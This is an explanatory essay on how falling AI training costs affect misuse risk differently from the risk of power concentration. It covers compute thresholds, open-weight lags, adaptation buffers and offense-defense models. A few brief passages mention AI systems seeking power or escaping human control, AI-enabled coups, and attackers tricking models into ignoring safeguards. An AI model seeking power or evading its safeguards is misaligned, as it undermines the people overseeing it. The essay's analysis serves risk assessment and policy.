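# Absolute and relative AI capability: why misuse risk and power-concentration risk can move separately

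## What absolute and relative capability mean

The cost of building an AI system that meets a given standard falls over time, often steeply. The lowest cost of training an image classifier (a program that names what a photograph shows) to 93% accuracy on ImageNet fell from $1,112.60 in 2017 to $4.60 in 2021, a factor of about 240, according to the Stanford AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022*. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs on which researchers have long compared such programs. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), a study of how AI abilities spread, opens with this case.

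A hobbyist in 2021 could therefore do for very little money what had taken a small research budget four years earlier. The hobbyist had not necessarily gained on the best-funded laboratories, because they had also advanced, and the price of the best results was rising. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on computing to train its language model GPT-3 in 2020, and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4, which it released in 2023.

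Absolute capability is what a system can do, measured against a fixed standard rather than against other systems. Relative capability is how much more one actor's systems can do than another's. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues observe in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) that any budget smartphone can now defeat a world chess champion. A phone and a supercomputer are equal by the absolute standard of beating the best human, but the difference in their strength matters when they play each other. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith drew a similar distinction in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), writing that an AI system's bid for power would depend on both its absolute capability and the opposition it faced. He was discussing AI systems acting for themselves, whereas the actors in what follows are people, companies and states.

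The frontier is the set of most capable systems existing at a given time, whether or not their makers have released them. Including unreleased systems matters in practice because public rankings leave them out. Hadshar notes in *Extreme power concentration* that companies already deploy some models without offering them to the public. The distance between the frontier and a follower is called the leader's lead or the follower's lag. A fixed capability is a set level of ability, such as scoring 93% on ImageNet or guiding a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure, whose cost can be tracked over the years.

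### Why costs fall and how capability spreads

Training gets cheaper because hardware and algorithms both improve. According to Pilz and colleagues, the computation per dollar from chips used for AI doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Better algorithms halved the computation needed to reach 93% on ImageNet every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Over four years, those rates imply that hardware cuts the cost of training fourfold and algorithms cut it fortyfold. Together the gains multiply to roughly 160-fold, the same order of magnitude as the fall in the ImageNet price.

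Pilz and colleagues describe the path from investment to performance with two functions. An investment of *i* dollars buys *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*) computing operations, and those operations yield performance *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*), so *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)). Both functions rise over time, so a given level of performance costs less each year (the access effect), and a given investment buys more performance (the performance effect).

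Effective compute combines the same gains in one quantity, computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a developer runs the same number of operations as last year with algorithms twice as efficient, its effective compute has doubled. Fogelson and colleagues use it to compare developers. Suppose two developers start with effective compute *C*₀ and both benefit from hardware and algorithms that improve by yearly factors *g*ₕ and *g*ₐ. After *t* years, a developer on a constant budget has (*g*ₐ*g*ₕ)ᵗ*C*₀. A frontier developer that also multiplies its raw computing power by *g*ᵢ each year has (*g*ᵢ*g*ₐ*g*ₕ)ᵗ*C*₀. Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge that treating the improvements as shared is a simplification, because frontier companies keep some of theirs secret.

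Few people will ever train an advanced model, however cheap training becomes, and most do not need to. They can pay to use one through a website or a programming interface. The developer keeps control of that access and can charge for it, build in safeguards and cut off a customer. People can also download an open-weight model, whose parameters, or weights (the numbers set during training), anyone can download, run and modify. Meta released Llama 2 this way in July 2023. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer supervise how people use them or retrieve the copies.

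Rival developers can also copy a capability. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research organization that tracks AI progress, describes how a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Developers can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a practice loosely called distillation. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has accused three Chinese companies of doing this to Claude. A state, a competitor or a terrorist group might also steal the weights. Through all these routes, what a capability costs the next person to use depends less on what it cost its first developer. A single release of weights can lower the next user's cost overnight, with no change in chips or algorithms.

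### Misuse and the concentration of power

Misuse risk is the risk that people use AI to do serious harm, for example in cyberattacks or with biological weapons. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that the user acts intentionally and "against the intent of the developer", which excludes accidents and harm that the developer intends. An October 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test of this kind of ability. In the test, run by Epoch AI's researchers, GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The browser's developers had published the fixes but had not yet shipped them to users, so an attacker could have struck in the interval with the same model, whose weights criminals can download.

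Power-concentration risk is the risk that AI lets one person, company or state escape the checks that others place on it. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs call power concentration extreme only when AI enables a small group to acquire power, the group uses that power to severely disempower a majority of people, and the new order is so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Adapting a definition from the sociologist Max Weber, they define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favors even when others resist.

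Power-concentration risk takes three forms, which differ in whom the winner has to overcome. In a coup, a small group takes over a state despite resistance from that state's own institutions. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes leaders who no longer need human supporters because they have replaced soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to them alone. In a monopoly, a company shuts out its rivals. Hadshar considers a developer that automates AI research first, pulls away from its competitors, and earns trillions of dollars a year as the only supplier of the most advanced AI. In the third form, one state dominates other countries. Stead and Hobbs mention a military advantage large enough to neutralize an adversary's deterrent, and an economy that far outgrows the rest of the world's.

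Papers differ on where to draw the line between the two risks. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) treats the concentration of power as a "top-down" form of misuse and misuse by ordinary citizens as the "bottom-up" form. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) puts it among systemic risks, which come from the way AI enters larger social and political systems. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, combines it with the unfair distribution of AI's benefits. The choice affects what counts as evidence. On the definitions above, power concentration includes a government using AI to crush its opposition, although that is plainly also a use of AI to do harm, but excludes a rise in inequality that leaves courts, elections and competitors in working order.

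### How to state a lead

Writers on AI measure one developer's lead over another as a ratio of resources, a difference in scores or a number of months.

The ratio compares inputs. By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 estimate that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the AI computing capacity of the world's largest data center, SpaceX's in Tennessee, a ratio of about fourteen to one. Progress that both sides share does not change such a ratio. In the formulas above, dividing the frontier developer's effective compute by the other's cancels *g*ₐ and *g*ₕ and leaves *g*ᵢᵗ, the part that comes from extra computing alone.

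The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one scale for comparing models. In the first five months of 2026, the best open-weight models scored on average 8 points below the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Epoch AI compares that gap to the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which were released about eight months apart.

To express the same gap in months, Epoch AI's analysts take the best open-weight model available on each day of the period and find the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. It would have been six if they had required the open-weight model to score strictly higher than the model it was catching up with, so the figure depends on what counts as catching up. It also depends on the tests used, and *How far behind are open models?* reports a longer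 lag on tests with private questions than on those with public ones. Company leaders also favor measuring gaps in months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that China was six to twelve months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, as quoted in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

Whether a gap has changed can depend on which of these units is used to measure it. Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that the best Chinese model's score had come within 2.7% of the best American model's, after a gap of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. Yet The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that American private investment in AI was 23 times China's, $285.9 billion against $12.4 billion. Investment is only a rough stand-in for computing power, but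 RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) made the same contrast with chips, reporting that Chinese models were catching up on tests while the United States owned far more chips, and better ones.

When the frontier speeds up or slows down, a follower's lag in months can stay the same while its lag in points changes. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier gained about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. A follower that stayed four months behind throughout would have trailed by fewer than 3 index points in the earlier period and by 5 in the later one.

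Two scores can conflict for the same pair of models. Suppose a task has many steps, a single mistake ruins it, and the leader makes half as many mistakes per step as the follower. Later, both become ten times more reliable.

| | Leader, earlier | Follower, earlier | Leader, later | Follower, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes per step | 1% | 2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Chance of finishing a ten-step task | 90% | 82% | 99% | 98% |
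| Longest task finished half the time | 69 steps | 34 steps | 693 steps | 346 steps |

The gap between the two models' success rates on the ten-step task shrinks from about 9 percentage points to 1, while the gap between the longest tasks they can manage grows from 35 steps to 347. The ratio of their error rates has stayed the same, and so has the lag in months if both models improved at a steady pace. The first two gaps move in opposite directions because a success rate cannot exceed 100%, whereas the length of a task has no upper limit.

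Fogelson and colleagues find this pattern when they project results from METR, an organization that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, based on how long the tasks take a human. In their projections from one underlying trend, the lead in task length keeps growing, while the lead in the chance of finishing a task of fixed length first widens and then closes. They call the curves stylized estimates, not forecasts. They advise policymakers to treat the choice of measure as a substantive decision, since it implies a view about which differences in capability matter.

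The claim examined here is that misuse risk depends on absolute capability, meaning what a cheap and widely available system can do, while power-concentration risk depends on relative capability, meaning how far the leader is ahead of everyone else. If the claim is right, falling costs can raise the risk of misuse without changing the risk of coups, monopoly or dominance by one state.

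## The case that misuse follows cost and power follows the lead

Someone who wants to make a dangerous pathogen needs an AI model good enough to guide the work, whether or not a better model exists elsewhere. A company that wants to shut out its rivals, or a state that wants to dominate its neighbors, also has to overcome the AI that those rivals and neighbors use. If everyone's systems improve equally, the pathogen maker gets closer to succeeding, while the company and the state gain no advantage over their opponents. The definition of power that Stead and Hobbs adapted from Weber also implies that what an actor gains from AI depends on what the people resisting it have.

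Cheaper AI raises the risk of misuse by giving more people access to it. Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, observe that as more actors gain a capability, the chance grows that one of them has malicious aims. Suppose one in every million people with access to some capability would use it for an attack. The chance that a group of users includes at least one such person depends on the size of the group, not on how capable the leading developer's best model is. For a thousand users it is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.1%, and for a million users it is about 63%.

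Tucker and colleagues give the example of deepfakes, fabricated videos of real people. A program that needed thousands of hours of footage of a person could imitate very few people. By 2019 researchers had built one that could work from as few as 32 video frames, so it could imitate almost anyone.

### One improvement, two effects

The access effect and the performance effect come from Tucker and colleagues, who asked what would happen if machine learning needed less data. They treat a system's performance as a function *f*(*d*) of the amount of data *d*, and assume that more data always helps, but with diminishing returns beyond some point. An improvement in efficiency makes *d* examples as useful as some larger number *g*(*d*) were before. Everyone with *d* examples now gets *f*(*g*(*d*)) instead of *f*(*d*), and reaching the old performance takes fewer examples, so a single improvement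 produces both effects.

Pilz and colleagues replaced data with money, and credit the earlier paper with introducing many of their ideas. Their functions for hardware and algorithms combine into a single curve, *p* = *f*(*i*), in which performance *p* rises with investment *i*. The curve moves up each year, so *f*ₜ₊₁(*i*) > *f*ₜ(*i*) for every level of investment.

Performance here means a direct measurement, such as a language model's error in predicting the next word. Pilz and colleagues distinguish it from capabilities, the real problems a model can solve. Performance rises smoothly, but a capability may appear abruptly once performance passes a certain level. They call one such capability Capability X and trace how it reaches three kinds of actor: a large investor trying to advance the frontier, a secondary actor such as a company building AI into its products, and an individual or small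 research group with very little money.

At the start, none of them can train a model that has Capability X. As the curve rises, the large investor reaches Capability X first, then the secondary actor, then the individual, even though none of the three has increased its spending. By the time the individual reaches it, the large investor has gone well beyond Capability X and may have found another dangerous ability, Capability Y, that nobody else can yet reproduce.

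Pilz and colleagues present their curves as conceptual and make no claim about how steep they are. Their model therefore shows that a capability can spread to everyone while the leader stays ahead, but not whether this has happened or how quickly it would.

### A worked example

Suppose a model's score is 10 × log₁₀(dollars × efficiency), where dollars are what the developer spends on training and efficiency starts at 1 and rises tenfold each year. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. In the first year, the leader spends $1 billion and scores 90, while a follower spends $10 million and scores 70. Suppose also that a model needs a score of at least 90 to help a novice carry out a dangerous task.

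| Year | Cost of a score of 90 | Leader | Follower | Gap | Gap if the leader triples its spending yearly | Gap if no score can exceed 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | 90 | 70 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | $100 million | 100 | 80 | 20 | 24.8 | 20 |
| 2 | $10 million | 110 | 90 | 20 | 29.5 | 20 |
| 3 | $1 million | 120 | 100 | 20 | 34.3 | 10 |
| 4 | $100,000 | 130 | 110 | 20 | 39.1 | 0 |
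| 5 | $10,000 | 140 | 120 | 20 | 43.9 | 0 |

After two years the follower gets the dangerous capability for $10 million, and after five years a hobbyist can get it for $10,000. The follower is still 20 points and two years behind the leader.

Two formulas show why the cost of the dangerous capability and the gap between leader and follower can change separately. If *e* is efficiency, a score of *s* costs 10^(*s*/10)/*e* dollars. If the leader spends *L* and the follower spends *F*, the gap between their scores is 10 log₁₀(*Le*) − 10 log₁₀(*Fe*), which simplifies to 10 log₁₀(*L*/*F*). The cost therefore depends on efficiency but not on either budget, while the gap depends only on the ratio of the budgets.

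The sixth column drops the assumption that budgets stay constant. Tripling the leader's spending adds 10 log₁₀3, or about 4.8 points, to the gap each year. The follower falls further behind in time, from two years to more than two and a half by year 4. The price of a score of 90 falls as before, so the opportunity for misuse grows at the same rate while the lead widens.

Real spending has grown at about this pace. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates that hardware investment for the largest training run grows roughly threefold a year. If that continued, the largest computing cluster would cost $200 billion by 2030. But the follower in the example spends the same amount every year, while real followers have increased their budgets too. The gap widens only if the leader's budget grows faster than theirs.

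The last column adds a ceiling of 110, which the leader reaches in year 2. The follower keeps gaining 10 points a year and draws level in year 4. Pilz and colleagues mention handwritten digit recognition, which passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s and has had little room to improve since. A ceiling can also be practical. If an application only has to recognize a fixed set of spoken commands, understanding rare words better doesn't make it more useful.

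A ceiling on capability may not end the leader's dominance. Pilz and colleagues point out that a company can use its early lead to tie customers to its products, as Google might by building its chatbot into its search engine and office software. Rivals could then match its model and still fail to win its customers.

### What the separation assumes

In the example, the leader and follower make the same gains in efficiency. Pilz and colleagues expect large developers to keep some gains for themselves, because they can hire top researchers, design their own chips and stop publishing their methods. OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but disclosed almost none of these details for GPT-4 in 2023.

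Suppose such secrecy limits the follower's yearly gain to fivefold while the leader's remains tenfold. The gap then grows by 3 points a year, and the follower needs nearly three years instead of two to reach a score of 90. In this case, secrecy slows the spread of the dangerous capability but also lengthens the lead, so a policy on publishing research must consider the two risks together.

The example also assumes that efficiency multiplies what each developer has, so that *f*(*d*) becomes *f*(*ad*). Tucker and colleagues consider both this case and one in which every developer receives the same fixed addition, so that *f*(*d*) becomes *f*(*d* + *c*). They suggest that the additive version may suit transfer learning, in which developers reuse what a system learned from one body of data to improve its performance on another task.

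If every developer instead received the equivalent of an extra $1 billion at the start, the leader's score would rise from 90 to 93 and the follower's from 70 to just over 90. The gap would shrink from 20 points to 3, and even the hobbyist would immediately have the dangerous capability. Releasing a strong open-weight model is more like this case than the multiplying one, because everyone who builds on the model gets the same head start, whatever their budget.

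In both versions the leader remains first. Tucker and colleagues conclude that greater efficiency doesn't change the order of the competitors, as long as they all have the same algorithms and keep their other assets. In a pure winner-take-all market, customers choose the best product even if it is only slightly better, so only the order matters. But a government that needs an overwhelming advantage to subdue another country cares about the size of the gap, which is much less certain to last than the order.

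Lastly, the argument requires that harm depend on a threshold. The price of a model that scores 90 measures the danger only if that model lets an attacker succeed no matter what AI other people have. Tucker and colleagues already doubted that this is always true. Software that finds security flaws helps an intruder break in, but it also helps a company fix its programs before releasing them. For attacks of that kind, cheaper AI helps both sides, and its net effect on misuse depends on which side gains more.

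### Policies aimed at the frontier and policies aimed at a fixed capability

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner uses the distinction to classify policies. A policy with a frontier target concerns the most advanced systems at any given time, which need the most computing power. A policy with a fixed-capability target concerns a set level of ability, such as enough to help a novice hack the American power grid or make smallpox in a garage. Toner puts terrorist misuse in the fixed-capability class because a terrorist who can already do one of these things doesn't need the best model in the world. She writes that a task that requires a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

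Toner compares AI with an imaginary history of nuclear weapons in which a bomb needs less uranium every year. At first, inspectors could watch large stocks of uranium and a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone who owned a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Inspections would become both more intrusive and less effective. Toner argues that AI, unlike nuclear technology, does develop in this way.

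For this reason, she thinks export controls on chips are useless for stopping someone from stacking eight graphics processors in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting how many organizations can assemble the hundreds of thousands of advanced chips that a frontier model may require. Similarly, she considers building location checks and locks into chips a poor defense against terrorists but a promising way to verify agreements between the United States and China.

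The worked example illustrates her argument. If a chip control prevents anyone without a license from spending more than $1 million on training, an unlicensed developer scores 60 at the start and gains 10 points a year. The developer reaches the dangerous score of 90 after three years, so the control only delays the risk of misuse. But the developer stays 30 points behind the leader for as long as the control lasts, so the control can preserve the lead indefinitely.

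Toner favors limited efforts to slow the spread of dangerous capabilities, provided that governments use the delay, which she calls an adaptation buffer, to prepare. But she rejects the idea of keeping such capabilities from terrorists forever. She adds that many people who argue for this in public turn out, when pressed, to worry at least as much about AI systems escaping human control. In her view, they cite terrorism because it sounds more respectable, and so end up defending a policy that suits a different danger.

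### Separate instruments for terrorists and rival states

Toner mainly argues against *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. They want to keep dangerous AI from terrorists permanently, which Toner thinks is impossible. But like Toner, they treat terrorists and rival states separately.

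Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterrence for rival states. A state that seemed about to gain a monopoly on vastly superior AI would threaten the survival of the others, so they would sabotage its project. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes relations between the leading powers. The measures they describe escalate from spying on developers to secretly damaging training runs, openly launching cyberattacks on data centers and, at the extreme, bombing them. A gap in capability between states provokes these measures, since in their words "superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities."

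Hendrycks and colleagues propose restricting access to AI for terrorists and small pariah states, which they call rogue actors. Governments would track advanced chips and stop smugglers, developers would guard their models' weights against theft, and safeguards would make models refuse dangerous requests. They cite Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. They fear that a similar group with AI assistance could do far worse. Such a group would need only enough help to make the weapon, and would not have to keep up with any government's AI program.

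They separate the two dangers because states respond to threats and rogue actors are less predictable. Deterrence works by influencing what a state intends to do, so for groups that cannot be deterred, they turn to limiting what those groups are able to do. This distinction is between kinds of actor, and it would hold even if both dangers depended on the same measure of capability. Their proposals support separating absolute from relative capability less directly, in that one is meant to prevent any one state from pulling far ahead and the other to prevent terrorists from reaching a certain level of capability.

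The policy tools also overlap. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss chip controls under the heading of terrorism, but they also expect the controls to stabilize deterrence between states by keeping large stocks of chips away from reckless governments. To defend the controls, they cite a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used to train models and the models' results on standard tests. This is good evidence that chips help determine who leads, but weaker evidence that controls will keep terrorists below a fixed level of capability, because better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach it.

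### Which models a compute threshold catches

Many lawmakers who want to regulate powerful models have used the amount of training computation to decide which ones to cover. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, a model falls into this class if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the European Commission designates it, using criteria such as its number of users. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. GPT-4 was the first to pass that threshold, according to Pilz and colleagues. The threshold stays the same even as developers' budgets change.

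Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many publicly released models will exceed such thresholds. They expect the world's total computing power for AI to grow about fourfold a year, and they divide the part used for training among models of different sizes. They compare fixed thresholds with "frontier-connected" ones, which move with the largest training run to date. The table gives their median forecasts for the EU's threshold and for one set at a tenth of the largest run. The third column is each year's total minus the previous year's.

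| Year | Total above 10²⁵ operations by year's end (90% range) | New models above 10²⁵ that year | New models within a factor of ten of the largest that year (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 22 | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 32 | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 40 | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 48 | 15 (7–35) |

The number of new models that meet the fixed threshold more than doubles in three years, while the number that meet the relative threshold barely changes.

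Kumar and Manning come close to assuming the second result, that the number of models near the top stays steady, because their projections keep the share of training computation going to models of each size relative to the largest about the same as it was from 2017 to 2023. The historical record gives the result some independent support. The number of models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations rose from none in 2020 to 19 in 2023, while the number released within a factor of ten of the largest went from 7 to 19, then to 16 and 11.

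A second forecast, from Epoch AI, points in the same direction but allows for more change in the relative count. Epoch AI expected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The first figure is close to Kumar and Manning's median of 24 for the end of 2026. Epoch AI also projected 11 new models in 2030 with more than a tenth of the largest run's computation, based on a weak historical trend of 11% growth a year. That projection ranges from 3 to 56 across its scenarios, depending on how many developers can afford to stay near the front.

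The actual number of models above 10²⁵ operations has also risen. Kumar and Manning cite 24 known models at the end of 2024. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33, plus another 22 that it thought were probably below the threshold but could not rule out. Growth past an older, lower threshold suggests how much further the count could rise. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* classes a model as large-scale if its training took over 10²³ operations, a fixed level that some regulations also use. Two notable models had passed that level in 2020. By May 2025, 156 had, or at least 324 counting less prominent models.

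In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to cross the EU's regulatory threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. Kumar and Manning suggest that regulators in this position can hire more staff and reduce the duties on less risky models, or exempt some models.

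Raising the threshold with the frontier would keep the workload steady, but it would also exempt models whose abilities have not changed. The largest training run on Epoch AI's 2025 list is that of xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations. A threshold at a tenth of that would have covered about 6 of the 25 listed models with numerical estimates. GPT-4, at 2.1 × 10²⁵, would have dropped out. This makes sense for a regulator worried about coups or monopolies, since nobody is likely to overpower rivals with a model that those rivals surpassed long ago. It does not make sense for a regulator worried about misuse, because GPT-4 could still do everything it could do in 2023.

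Kumar and Manning therefore write that the choice of threshold depends partly on whether a model's risks come from the absolute amount of computation behind it or from the amount relative to the frontier. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists the risks that developers of the most advanced models must address under the EU's rules: cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights. Cyberattacks and manipulation depend at least partly on what a model can do, however many better models exist, so there is a stronger case for judging these risks by a fixed standard than by a relative one.

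A fixed amount of computation is nevertheless a poor proxy for a fixed capability. If the algorithms behind language models improved as fast as those for ImageNet did, halving the computation needed every nine months, then a capability that took 10²⁵ operations in 2023 would take about 6 × 10²³ three years later. Over those three years, the threshold would have to fall sixteenfold to keep covering the same capability, but rise nearly a hundredfold to keep pace with the largest training run, which Epoch AI expected to grow 4.6-fold a year.

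Some models already show the problem. Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, took 7.9 × 10²⁴ operations to train, just under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. When Epoch AI estimated its training computation from its test results alone, it got 1.5 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold. The method is typically wrong by a factor of about two, so this one case is weak evidence, but rising efficiency would produce this kind of gap. Specialized models can fall much further below the threshold. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, an early version of Google DeepMind's protein-structure system, needed only about 10²⁰ operations, a hundred-thousandth of the threshold, and that similar tools for biological design could help someone develop a weapon.

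## The case that misuse also depends on a gap, between attackers and defenders

The fixed threshold in the worked example left out defenses, but the success of many real attacks depends on how well other people have prepared. A hacker has to find a flaw that the software's developers haven't fixed, and a virus does less damage to a vaccinated population. If a hospital's security team has a better model than the hacker, the hacker's model may do little harm, even though its abilities haven't changed. On this view, misuse also depends on relative capability, but the comparison is between attackers and defenders, not between the leader and its rivals.

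Toner writes in a footnote to her essay that some people have told her the frontier is what matters for misuse after all. They argue that a defender with a GPT-6-level model could stop attacks devised with a GPT-5-level one, or use a newer Claude model to develop vaccines against viruses engineered with an older one. She accepts that this can partly work in some cases, but she doesn't think it justifies trying to keep weaker models from spreading.

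Pilz and colleagues arrive at a similar idea from their model of how capabilities spread. Because large developers stay ahead, they could offer security software that detects and blocks attacks by people with weaker models. Their advantage is largest over individuals, who have little computing power, and smallest over authoritarian states and irresponsible companies that can train models close to the frontier. Even if a performance ceiling made everyone's models equally good, a large developer could run more copies than an attacker and run them faster.

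### The parts of expected harm

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues trace harm through a chain of events. Someone develops a capability, it spreads, a user does something dangerous with it, an initial harm follows, and that harm leads to wider damage. In one of their examples, a criminal uses AI to write deceptive emails to an arms manufacturer's staff. The initial harm is that the criminal gains access to the company's secrets, and the wider damage includes the lives lost if a foreign state buys the secrets and copies a weapon.

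A simple product covers the same chain from the point at which the capability spreads:

expected harm = *N* × *m* × *s* × *d*

Here *N* is the number of people with access to the capability, *m* is the share of them who attempt an attack, *s* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *d* is the average damage from a successful attack. Suppose that 10 million people have access, one in a million attempts an attack, 20% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $50 million in damage. The expected harm is $100 million. If cheaper AI gives access to 100 million people, the expected harm rises to $1 billion. It returns to $100 million if defenders then use better tools to cut the success rate from 20% to 2%.

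| Part | What changes it | Kind of capability | Intervention in Bernardi and colleagues' scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| *N*, people with access | The price of a fixed capability, releases of weights | Absolute | Limits on development and diffusion |
| *m*, share who attempt an attack | Motives, fear of punishment, access to materials | Mostly neither | Avoidance |
| *s*, chance of success | The attacker's model and skill, the target's defenses | Both | Defense |
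| *d*, damage from a success | Backup systems, medical care, repair plans | Mostly neither | Remedy |

An attacker's chance of success depends on both absolute and relative capability. An attacker who can't write a working program will fail even against an undefended target, but above that minimum, the outcome depends increasingly on what the defender has done. Tests of dangerous capabilities often leave out the defender. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs models against simulated corporate networks that have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A model that gets further through such a network has gained absolute capability, but its chance of breaking into a well-defended company may have risen by less.

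Bernardi and colleagues use "adaptation" to mean anything that reduces the harm from a given capability without changing who has it. Adaptation covers the last three rows of the table. They call a society resilient if it can repeatedly identify risks, choose responses, and carry them out while measuring whether they work. Carrying out responses can be very slow. They point out that countries took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

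The separation between absolute and relative capability is therefore exact only when defenses stay the same. Cheaper AI increases the number of people who could attack regardless of what defenses exist, but the harm they cause depends on whether defenses also improve.

### The adaptation buffer

A lead can help defenders even if they never use a better model to fight off an attack, because it gives them time. Toner's adaptation buffer is the time between when a dangerous capability is first seen at the frontier and when it becomes widely available. During the buffer, defenders know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

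AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) estimates that the leading open-weight models trail the frontier in cyber skills by four to seven months. Suppose defenders start work when a frontier model first shows it can carry out a new kind of attack, and need nine months to install protection. Attackers with open-weight models would then have the capability two to five months before the defenders finish. With the lag of six to ten months that AISI measured through most of 2025, defenders would have been exposed for at most three months, and not at all if the lag was nine months or more.

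Toner describes two ways to lengthen the buffer. The first is to delay its end through limited efforts to slow the spread of a capability. She approves of the usual pattern, in which companies keep their newest models private and openly available equivalents follow months or years later. The second is to start the buffer earlier by forecasting dangerous capabilities better. She cites trials of how much AI helps people make biological weapons, and an OpenAI report that its Deep Research system was close to meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Toner concluded in 2025 that the buffer for that capability had already begun.

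In the nine-month example, delaying open-weight models by three months would reduce the exposure to two months at most. A reliable forecast three months before the capability appeared would have the same effect, provided that defenders acted on it, and would not keep the technology from anyone.

The lag of open-weight models is only a rough estimate of the buffer. Attackers may not have to wait for an open-weight model if they can obtain a closed model's weights or trick it into ignoring its safeguards. Bernardi and colleagues mention that Meta's Llama leaked online a week after the company began giving it to researchers on request. But defenders sometimes get early access. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos, its most capable model for cyber work, to a small group of organizations through a program called Project Glasswing, so they could fix their software before attackers had anything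 similar.

Toner warns that the buffer may still be too short. Critical infrastructure may be extremely hard to secure, or someone may discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Such a technique would leave almost no buffer, because attackers would already have the weights. She is also pessimistic about a period of very fast progress in which several threats arrive together. If a new dangerous capability appeared every four months and each left society exposed for two months, society would be exposed half the time, and if each exposure lasted five months, society would never be fully protected.

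### How attack and defense grow together

The nine-month example assumes that defenders eventually catch up. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) examine when this is likely. They ask how an attacker's chances change as both sides invest more, and build a simple model of the search for zero-days, which are software flaws that the developers don't know about.

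Suppose a program has *N* flaws. The attacker has the resources to find *A* flaws, and the defender has the resources to find *D*. Each searches at random, and the defender fixes whatever it finds. The attacker can use only the flaws the defender has missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is *A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*, as long as neither *A* nor *D* is greater than *N*. The table applies this formula to a program with 100 flaws. Once a side has the resources to find all 100, more resources don't change the result.

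| Flaws the attacker finds | Usable flaws if the defender can find as many | Usable flaws if the defender can find twice as many |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 25 | 18.8 | 12.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 0 |
| 75 | 18.8 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

More searching for flaws helps the attacker at first, because the attacker and defender each find only a few, and mostly different ones. Once both find most of the flaws, more searching helps the defender, who has already fixed nearly everything the attacker discovers. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

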